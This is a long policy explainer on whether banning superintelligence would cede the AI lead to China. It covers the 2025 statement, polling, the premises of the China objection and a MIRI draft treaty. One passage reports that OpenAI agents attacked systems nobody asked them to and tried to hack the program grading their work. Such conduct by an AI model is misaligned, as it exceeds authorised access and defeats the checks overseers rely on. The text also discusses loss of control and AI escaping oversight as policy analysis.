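# Would banning superintelligence hand the AI lead to China?

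## What a superintelligence ban is and why China comes up

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. A superintelligence ban is a law or treaty that would forbid anyone to try to build it, at least until there was good reason to think it would be safe. Since October 2025, well over 100,000 people have signed a public call for one. Critics often raise the China objection, which is that if the United States and its allies stopped, Chinese developers would carry on, build superintelligence first, and take the lead in AI and the power that comes with it.

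### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across cognitive tasks, and researchers usually expect it to arrive before superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of American adults, used familiar jobs to explain both levels to people with no background in the field. In its examples, an AGI could diagnose and treat patients as well as a specialist doctor, or draft binding contracts. A superintelligent system could plan a military campaign and outmanoeuvre opposing human organisations.

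A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one in June 2026, when the White House barred it for a couple of weeks over fears that users could bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. Newer models have since overtaken it, as happens to every frontier model within months.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. They measure it in chips or in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), so a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia chips has ten times the compute of one with 10,000 of the same kind. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 this way in January 2025. A developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies on their machines.

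Recursive self-improvement is when AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so that progress speeds up. A model might design and run the experiments that train its successor, which would then do the same job better and faster.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind. AI also does a growing share of AI development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that in four years models had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He contrasted this change with the slowness of political institutions. By September, he thought that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry and that AI had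 been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In January, he had called China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and the country most likely to overtake it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. The statement names no country, enforcing body or date.

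The definition of superintelligence varies slightly. The statement's preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead, a threshold that developers would reach sooner. Legislators drafting a ban would have to choose between the two.

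The list of signatories drew attention because the people on it agree about so little else. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most eminent AI researchers, signed. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with two other signatories, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, and he is harder to dismiss as naive about foreign rivals. By the end of that month almost 65,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, including eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind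 and Meta. Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist, was also on the list. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures.

The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, while 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64% into the 30% of respondents who said never and the 34% who would accept superhuman AI once someone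 had confirmed that people could control it.

These figures need some care because an organisation that campaigns for a ban released them, and respondents had first read a short briefing. The briefing mentioned enormous benefits and extreme risks, and said many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman in months or even weeks. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, then stretched the 5% into the claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But in the full results, 16% of respondents were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible, and the pollsters classed another 16% as ambiguous.

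In a result that bears directly on China, Bryson Gillette reported that 59% of respondents called competing with other countries a good reason to build superhuman AI. Since 64% opposed building it now, at least 23% held both views. Both reasons had more support among those who knew most about AI: 65% counted foreign competition as a good reason to build, and 77% counted the danger of uncontrollable systems as a good reason not to. Respondents rated each reason separately, so they didn't have to say which mattered more.

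### A ban, a pause and pacing

Three proposals get mixed up in this debate, and they would cost the United States very different amounts of ground.

A pause on AI stops development of all frontier models. In March 2023 the same institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request covered such systems even if they were far from superintelligence.

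A ban on superintelligence would, at least on paper, let companies keep building ordinary AI, such as medical tools, coding assistants and better chatbots, as long as it fell short of superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the statement as demanding a ban only on actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He adds that its loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within a few years, so a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect them for now. Russell denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

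That reassurance was easier to accept in October 2025 than it is now. If superintelligence is likely to come from AI systems that do AI research, a ban would have to restrict work that the leading companies have already begun to have any effect, which would make it more like a pause.

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that any workable version of the statement's ban would need global coordination to stop everyone, and that the body in charge would itself be a danger. He also could not see how existing research would proceed under the "until proven safe" condition. Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to put into practice. The two bans also differ in the risk of acting alone, a point neither man seems to have pressed. A country that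 ends child labour loses comparatively little if a rival does not follow, whereas critics of a superintelligence ban think the loss from stopping alone could be permanent.

Pacing is the mildest of the three. It means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The signatories wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, and observed that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition that popular video creators have promoted, calls directly for "a global slowdown through international agreements".

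Amodei wants the AI industry to slow down, which he calls pacing, but he opposes a ban. In his September essay he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he dismissed the 2023 pause as premature because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was a version of the China objection, that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

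### How China moved to the centre of the argument

The dispute that brought the issue into American politics unfolded over about a week. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, dates its start to 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He cited the speed of progress and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

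Unusually, his rivals agreed with him. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signalled support. Altman also promised to let outside evaluators work inside OpenAI, matching an offer from Anthropic, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In principle, any of these companies could have slowed down immediately, but each was competing with the others, and the White House did not want to lose its edge over China.

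President Trump rejected the slowdown within days. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*), presenting the choice as one about beating China. He also called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Commentators repeated the theme, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei had asked Washington in the same essay to keep powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of Chinese hands, and Beijing's official reply to his plan was also hostile (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

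Some of the opposition had nothing to do with China. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors, and told companies worried about their own models to slow down without asking anyone's permission. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, thought the risks were exaggerated. Seven weeks before the midterm elections, Garekar found that congressional leaders of both parties said something should be done but had no firm plan. A ban on superintelligent AI was one of several loose proposals under discussion.

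Amodei had proposed a slowdown that included negotiations with Beijing, not a ban. Trump and his allies raised the China objection against it in much the same words that others use against a full ban. An objection that can be made equally well against any proposal has to be broken into parts before anyone can judge it. The order of the questions below matters because an early answer can change how important a later one is.

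1. Which version of the argument is the speaker making? Losing sales to Chinese companies is a much smaller matter than losing a war to a Chinese superintelligence.
2. Whom would the ban bind? The objection is at its strongest against a unilateral ban, which one country or group of allies adopts whatever its rivals do. If China had signed too, the worry would become cheating.
3. How many months ahead is the United States, and how fast would a pause use them up?
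4. Is China trying to build superintelligence, or mainly to spread the AI that already exists through its factories and public services?
5. What has the Chinese government officially committed itself to?
6. What do Chinese scientists and companies say about safety, and do their actions match?
7. Could whoever came first control the system? If not, winning the race brings no advantage to anyone.
8. How likely is each outcome, and how bad? A small chance of a very large loss can outweigh a probable small one.
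9. Should a country stop first, or wait for a reciprocal commitment, a promise that holds only while the rival keeps a matching one?
10. What happened in the past when one side gave up a dangerous technology before the other?

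## Identify which version of the argument is being made

People usually make the China objection in a single sentence. On 13 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, told CNN, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). He presumably meant "overtake". His sentence leaves out most of the argument, which makes it easy to agree with but hard to check.

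### The six premises

Against a ban on superintelligence, the full argument runs like this:

1. The ban binds the United States and its allies.
2. It does not bind China.
3. China would carry on trying to build superintelligence.
4. China could succeed.
5. China could control what it built and use it for its own ends.
6. That outcome would be worse than the risks of American companies building superintelligence.

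If any of the first four premises is false, a ban does not hand superintelligence to China, however bad that outcome would be. If premise 5 is false, nobody could control a Chinese system, so it would endanger everyone, including China. An American ban would not have prevented this, but the objection is then only that a unilateral ban is useless, which is a reason to want China included in the ban. Accepting premise 5 is instead a reason to want America to build superintelligence first. Premise 6 is a comparison, so a person can grant the other five and still favour a ban if they think American companies would probably lose control of what they built.

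People who make the argument tend to state one or two premises and leave the listener to fill in the rest. Amodei has done the most to defend premise 3. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he wrote that if companies in democracies all stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He argued that AI has too much economic and military value for them to give up, and that nobody has a way to enforce an agreement. He also thought that stopping the technology was untenable because the recipe for powerful AI, data plus raw computation, is so simple, which supports premise 4. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the claim that China will "just jump ahead and beat us" if America slows down "absolutely correct", but he was discussing something far milder than a ban, US bills to measure and perhaps restrict AI risks. His September plan for pacing includes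 talks with Beijing, so he must now think premise 3 is at least partly open to negotiation.

Johnson's remarks show how premise 2 can go unnoticed. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that two days after the CNN interview, he told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". He also rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, although such an agency is one of the few things that could bind China as well. He did expect Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" when they met later that month, so he had not ruled out every arrangement between the two countries.

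Johnson also told reporters that day that AI companies should slow down if they wanted to. That is hard to reconcile with his objection, because the country would lose as much ground to China if the leading American companies all slowed down by choice as it would if Congress ordered them to. He may have expected them not to slow down, or he may have objected mainly to government regulation. Either way, China was not his only reason, since he told CNN that regulation could "smother American innovation".

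### Commercial position, military balance or world domination

The next step is to establish what the speaker thinks the United States would lose. In June 2026, Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, covered most of the possibilities when he called AI an economic race, a national security race and "a moral race for our country" (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). These are separate arguments, and a superintelligence ban affects some much more than others.

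In the commercial version, American companies lose customers, skilled staff and influence to Chinese ones. Vice President JD Vance included this version in May 2026 when he said that Trump saw AI as an important tool "not just for our economy, but for our military", as reported in The Dialog's *JD Vance says Pope Leo's AI encyclical will carry global influence*. It is the easiest version to believe but the weakest argument against a ban on superintelligence, because companies could keep selling ordinary AI under such a ban and can win back lost customers later. It is a stronger argument against a pause, or against a ban so strict that it works like a pause.

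Banks's "moral race" mostly belongs here too. Bill Drexel, a senior fellow at the conservative Hudson Institute, explains the worry in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026). Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", and cheap Chinese models are spreading abroad, especially in developing countries. Drexel fears "a world awash in cheap, authoritarian AI" that outsells slightly better American products. That could happen without anyone building superintelligence, and winning the race to superintelligence might not prevent it.

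The military version of the argument is about weapons and cyberattacks. "We cannot allow China to leap ahead of us", said Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, in November 2025, and he went on to name weapons, cyberattacks on American industry, and long-term economic and national security. *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) sets the quotation beside remarks that Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made in September 2026. Coons was introducing a resolution in favour of American dominance in AI and restrictions on chip exports to China, and was not talking about a ban (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Cotton introduce resolution to affirm America's artificial intelligence dominance*, 2025). Two more senators from each party sponsored the resolution, so the concern is bipartisan. A senator could support denying China chips and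 still want both countries to stop short of superintelligence.

Johnson's argument is also mostly military. He said that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). By 29 September, after a White House meeting with the heads of the AI companies, his position was milder. He spoke of balancing the benefits of AI, the need to keep "our edge over China", and safety, according to the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson's *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026). China was now one consideration among several, which leaves room for slowing AI development somewhat if the danger is great enough.

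In the domination version, whoever builds superintelligence first rules everyone else, perhaps for good. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" sounds like this, although he didn't say what winning would bring. He was answering a reporter who had asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. Bessent went further, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. EFE's *Estados Unidos* (2026) reports his reasoning that a Chinese lead would make America's other strategic strengths irrelevant, and that even its defence budget would no longer be enough to protect it.

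*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives the fullest statement of this version. It predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that authoritarian governments could use it for "world conquest" and total control at home. Vance seemed to have something similar in mind in 2025, when he told the New York Times that China might not pause if America did, and that people could end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*). His wording would also fit a world that only depends on Chinese products, which would be unpleasant but much easier to escape.

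Some critics of the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* treated it as unilateral disarmament. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the launch, predicted that "a Western retreat would hand them [the Chinese government] a monopoly on superintelligence". The statement names no country, so the critic assumes that the ban would apply only to the West. The article also warns about North Korea, Iran, terrorists and criminal gangs. A treaty with China would not by itself stop any of them, but premise 4 is much less plausible for a criminal gang than for China.

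The writer also believes that creating superintelligence is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty", and would presumably oppose a ban even if China had signed it. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who raises the China objection whether they would support a ban that verifiably bound China. Someone who answers no has another reason for opposing the ban, which deserves to be considered separately.

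Drexel doubts the domination version. He argues that it requires a breakthrough the winner can defend, and that Chinese companies trail American ones by too little for either side to get far ahead. He points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Writing in June, he also relied on researchers' growing scepticism that AI would soon improve itself faster than people could. That support is weaker now, because by September Amodei thought such self-improvement had begun. Drexel's point about the small gap also assumes that both countries keep developing AI. Under a unilateral ban, one would stop and the other could build a growing lead for as long as the ban lasted.

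### The case at its strongest

The best argument for the objection combines the military and domination versions without assuming that the race has a single finish line. Most of it is in Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026). Anthropic regards China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented companies working at the frontier, so if America and its allies stopped, no other democracy could keep pace with China. Anthropic also reports that the Chinese army already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A government could deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks.

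Anthropic's example is one of its own models, Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find flaws in software and chain them together into an attack without human help. If a Chinese company had built it first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it, possibly against American infrastructure. This is the most persuasive part of the military case, because a cyberattack needs no new factories or weapons.

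From there the advantage could grow. More capable AI would speed up research on AI itself, as well as on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so a lead in AI would widen into a lead in other military technologies. Authoritarian governments have also always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and people sometimes refuse. AI could do much of that work instead, which would weaken this limit on their power. Together, these effects might make the United States' loss irreversible, since lifting the ban later would help only if the country could still catch up.

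Supporters of this view can also defend it on safety grounds. Anthropic argues that a close race pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. It says a comfortable American lead would leave time for safety work and give Washington more influence over safety in China. Aschenbrenner likewise thought every month of lead would matter for safety.

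Anthropic has a commercial interest in some of the policies it recommends, since it sells frontier models and those policies would hold back its Chinese competitors. Its paper argues for those policies, chiefly tighter chip controls, and not for an unrestrained race. Supporters of a ban can also use the paper's claim that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability cheaply. Elgan, a technology journalist, draws the natural conclusion that when American companies rush ahead, they speed up Chinese AI as well. If so, an American halt would also slow China, though probably not stop it, and premise 4 would take longer to come true than it first seems.

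Premise 6 has its own difficulty, because racing is dangerous even if nobody loses control of an AI system. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country arms itself for defence, its rival sees preparations for attack and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Building superintelligence therefore carries some risk of war as well as the risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The argument needs care, however, because Washington would face the same temptation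 if China were about to pull ahead.

### What it means to lead

Every version of the argument depends on the word "lead", which people seldom define. This was Bauschard's main complaint the day after Amodei published his September essay. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, and thinks it should keep pace. But he disputes Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger because China could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones. He found this "more asserted than demonstrated".

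He began by asking what China would lead in. America could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, vehicles, hospitals and government offices. One country might be ahead in cyberattack and the other in robotics. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* distinguishes between compute, models and applications, which might one day include weapons systems. The historian of finance Sebastian Mallaby suggests in *The AI Trilemma* that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. Even Anthropic, which considers the intelligence of models the most important front, accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely.

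The next question is how large the lead would be and how long it would last. It helps to define a lead as the number of months the follower takes to reach a capability that the leader already has. This definition is useful only once the capability is named. As Bauschard notes, an American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. That change at the top of a leaderboard would not alter what either country could do to the other, but an advantage that lasted through several rounds of new models might.

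Bauschard's hardest question is how better models would have a military effect. To turn them into drones, someone still has to find the minerals, make the components, build the factories, supply the energy, and train and move the units that will use them. He does describe a lead that would matter, in which China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software, and American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover. Unlike "China is winning", this is a specific gap in capability that people could test for.

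Anthropic's point about research is the best reply to all this. If AI could speed up every kind of research, then a country ahead in AI would soon be ahead in cyber defence, robotics, chip design and weapons as well, and it would matter much less where the lead began. The lead might also last, because each model would help build a better successor. This reply is stronger for superintelligence than for today's models, but physical limits would still apply. A superintelligent engineer would need time to open a mine or build a chip factory, though perhaps much less than people would.

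Bauschard answers that we shouldn't assume a government will still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and everything else. He points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when he discusses China. This is a problem for the domination version of the argument, because other kinds of national strength can offset the advantage from weaker AI, and AI strong enough to overwhelm them may not obey whoever built it.

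That doesn't refute the objection, because there could be a stage in between, when AI is strong enough to transform a country's research and still does what its government wants. The domination argument works only if this stage exists and lasts long enough for China to exploit it. The military argument alone requires less, since a few months of superiority in cyberattack might do great harm. But it also doesn't require superintelligence, so its proponents have to explain why a country that stopped just short of superintelligence could not defend itself with the advanced AI it was still free to build.

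### Evidence for and against each premise

The domination version requires all six premises. The commercial version does not need premises 4 and 5, but it therefore has little bearing on superintelligence in particular.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The ban binds the United States and its allies | A law or treaty in force, with penalties for American and allied companies | A text that takes effect only once China joins, or that nobody enforces |
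| 2. It does not bind China | China's refusal to sign, or to let anyone check what its companies are doing | A treaty that includes China, with working verification (the means by which each side checks the other) |
| 3. China would carry on | State money and official targets for superintelligence; companies that keep pursuing it after America stops | Plans and spending that mostly favour applied AI; Chinese limits on China's own frontier companies |
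| 4. China could succeed | Enough compute, and progress that continues without American models to copy | Lasting chip shortages; Chinese gains that depend on distillation |
| 5. China could control and use the result | Methods that reliably keep the most capable models under control, in the hands of Chinese companies | Failures of control that grow with capability, whichever country builds the models |
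| 6. That would be worse than America building it | Much better safety practice in America; signs that a Chinese advantage would be large, usable and permanent | Similar chances of loss of control in both countries; a high risk that racing leads to war |

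## Check whom the proposed bans would bind

The China objection assumes that a ban would bind the United States and its allies but not China. The most detailed proposal, however, would put China under the same limits as the United States and also give it a veto. A leading campaign for a worldwide ban opposes stopping data-centre construction in America alone. A bill now in Congress comes close to what critics describe, because it would bind only the United States, but it would not ban superintelligence.

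### How signatories read the 2025 statement

The *Statement on Superintelligence* leaves open who would impose the prohibition, and its supporters have given different answers. Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of the technology industry, addressed the leaders of both countries when he signed. In remarks that Mowshowitz collected, Harris wrote that neither side "wins" by building something vastly smarter than itself that it cannot control. He argued that the two governments could agree, noting that Xi Jinping had personally asked for his last meeting with President Biden to include a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That commitment is encouraging, but it required both sides to give up little, and a ban on superintelligence would require them to give up a great deal.

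Tegmark, whose institute published the statement, seems to have national laws in mind. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate, he said he had deliberately kept the wording vague and left the details to experts. The law he described resembles drug regulation. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to convince independent experts that the likely harms were acceptably small and, for instance, that the system would not overthrow the US government.

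An American regulator of that kind would have no power over a developer in Hangzhou. Tegmark thinks it would not need any, because he expects the Chinese Communist Party to stop Chinese companies from building something that could overthrow the party. He expects each country to hold back for its own reasons, without a treaty.

Harris's reading contradicts premise 2 of the objection, that the ban does not bind China. Tegmark's reading largely accepts premise 2 and disputes premise 3, that China would carry on. Tegmark called the China argument "baloney", but his version of the ban is the most vulnerable to it, because it depends entirely on his being right that China would not carry on.

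### A draft treaty led by the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a complete draft treaty in fifteen articles, which supplies the details that the statement leaves out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. They offer the treaty as an example for governments to negotiate over, and its numbers are their best guesses.

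They agree with critics about unilateral bans. They write that a halt "must extend to all countries" because otherwise the less cautious would keep going. They estimate that if only America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, somebody else would probably overtake them in a couple of years, so the draft is meant to cover every country.

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would be the first two members of its Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body would carry out inspections and set standards, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would last at most thirty days unless the council agreed to keep it.

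**How much training.** The central limits concern the compute that goes into training a model.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, opens its code and data to inspection and uses only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors on site must both consent in writing |
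| Above 10^24 FLOP | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | A ban |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale.

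Under the middle rule, an American company would need a Chinese inspector's signature to train even a modest new model, and a Chinese company would need an American inspector's. Many people in Washington would find that intolerable, but the rule would bind China too.

Training limits are useless if a country can hide the hardware. Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and either move it to a site that inspectors can monitor or register it as one. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models.

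The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an undeclared cluster that size could run small experiments but would struggle to break the main ban. The 16 chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so almost no hobbyists could afford them.

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a fixed compute ceiling would permit steadily more dangerous models, and eventually home computers would be enough to train them. The draft would therefore restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery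 or climate modelling, could continue.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. This is probably the hardest part to enforce. A large data centre needs a lot of electricity and is hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues accept that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If such a country tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the facilities. A member that cheated would face the same measures. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

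That is a fairly good answer to the slogan in Mindplex that "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it", at least for most potential outlaws. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. A small country without access to either company's products would find it very hard to build a frontier model. China would be harder to pressure because it has nuclear weapons and, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, an emerging chip industry. The pressure in the draft treaty would work best if China helped apply it, and the treaty offers no realistic way to force a ban on China.

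### Weak points in the draft

The draft lets members demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if the Executive Council agrees by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block an inspection of a site on its own territory. Each would still have its own satellites, spies and informants, and either could act alone under the draft if it had credible evidence of a violation. A sceptic could still fairly argue that the treaty might bind China less in practice than on paper.

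Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, raises a more basic doubt in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, his reply to a call for a treaty by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI. Kaplan argues that no test can separate superintelligence from ordinary AI, or research that leads to it from research that does not. He adds that nobody can tell from satellite images whether a data centre is training a model or streaming films. If he is right, nobody could tell whether China was complying, and a global ban might restrain only the countries that chose to obey it.

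The MIRI draft avoids some of this. Its inspectors would check inside the buildings how the owners were using their chips. They also would not have to recognise superintelligence, because the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks the limits as an attempt to build it. This makes the rules easier to apply, but it also supports another of Kaplan's points, that an effective ban would have to stop far more than superintelligence, since a ceiling below the level of 2024 models amounts to a pause on all frontier AI.

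Scher and colleagues list ceding the US technological lead among the drawbacks of the halt they propose, along with lost benefits from AI, harm to industry and the risk that inspectors would learn secrets. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous. Ceding the lead would not mean handing it to China, though critics could quote the paper that way. American companies would lose their chance to stay ahead by training bigger models, but Chinese companies would be under the same limit. Unless China cheated, it could not use the halt to build something stronger than the best American models.

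The draft is also out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. AI now does more of the research itself, so inspectors would probably also have to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and more intrusive. Further delay makes the treaty harder to verify in both countries.

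### Would other countries join?

The proposed treaty would include China, but China might not sign it. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger.

The boldest case for that expectation is *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat and would want to help enforce a ban. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons, but it has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die. If a leader still failed to see the danger, an alliance of great powers could warn that it would treat any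 attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival.

The argument is sound if leaders come to believe that building superintelligence is suicide. But Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a country might gamble if its leaders thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing them great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Many experts hold views closer to that gamble than to certain death, putting the risk of extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. Scher and colleagues think 10% should be enough to persuade governments, and perhaps it should, but Yudkowsky and Soares's example suggests it might not be. The treaty could also fail because one leader was more optimistic about the odds than the rest.

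Scher and colleagues do not expect everyone to be persuaded at once, so they propose smaller steps. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They could then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other before very large training runs. Binding limits would come later, after both had tested ways of checking them. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) traces China's willingness to discuss an international institution to govern AI back to October 2023, but discussing one is a much smaller commitment than letting American inspectors into Chinese data centres.

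### Why ControlAI opposes a US-only ban on data centres

People can want a ban on superintelligence and still take the China objection seriously. ControlAI campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but it opposes an American ban on new data centres. Leahy and Alfour set out the group's case in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, where they call such a ban "unilateral disarmament".

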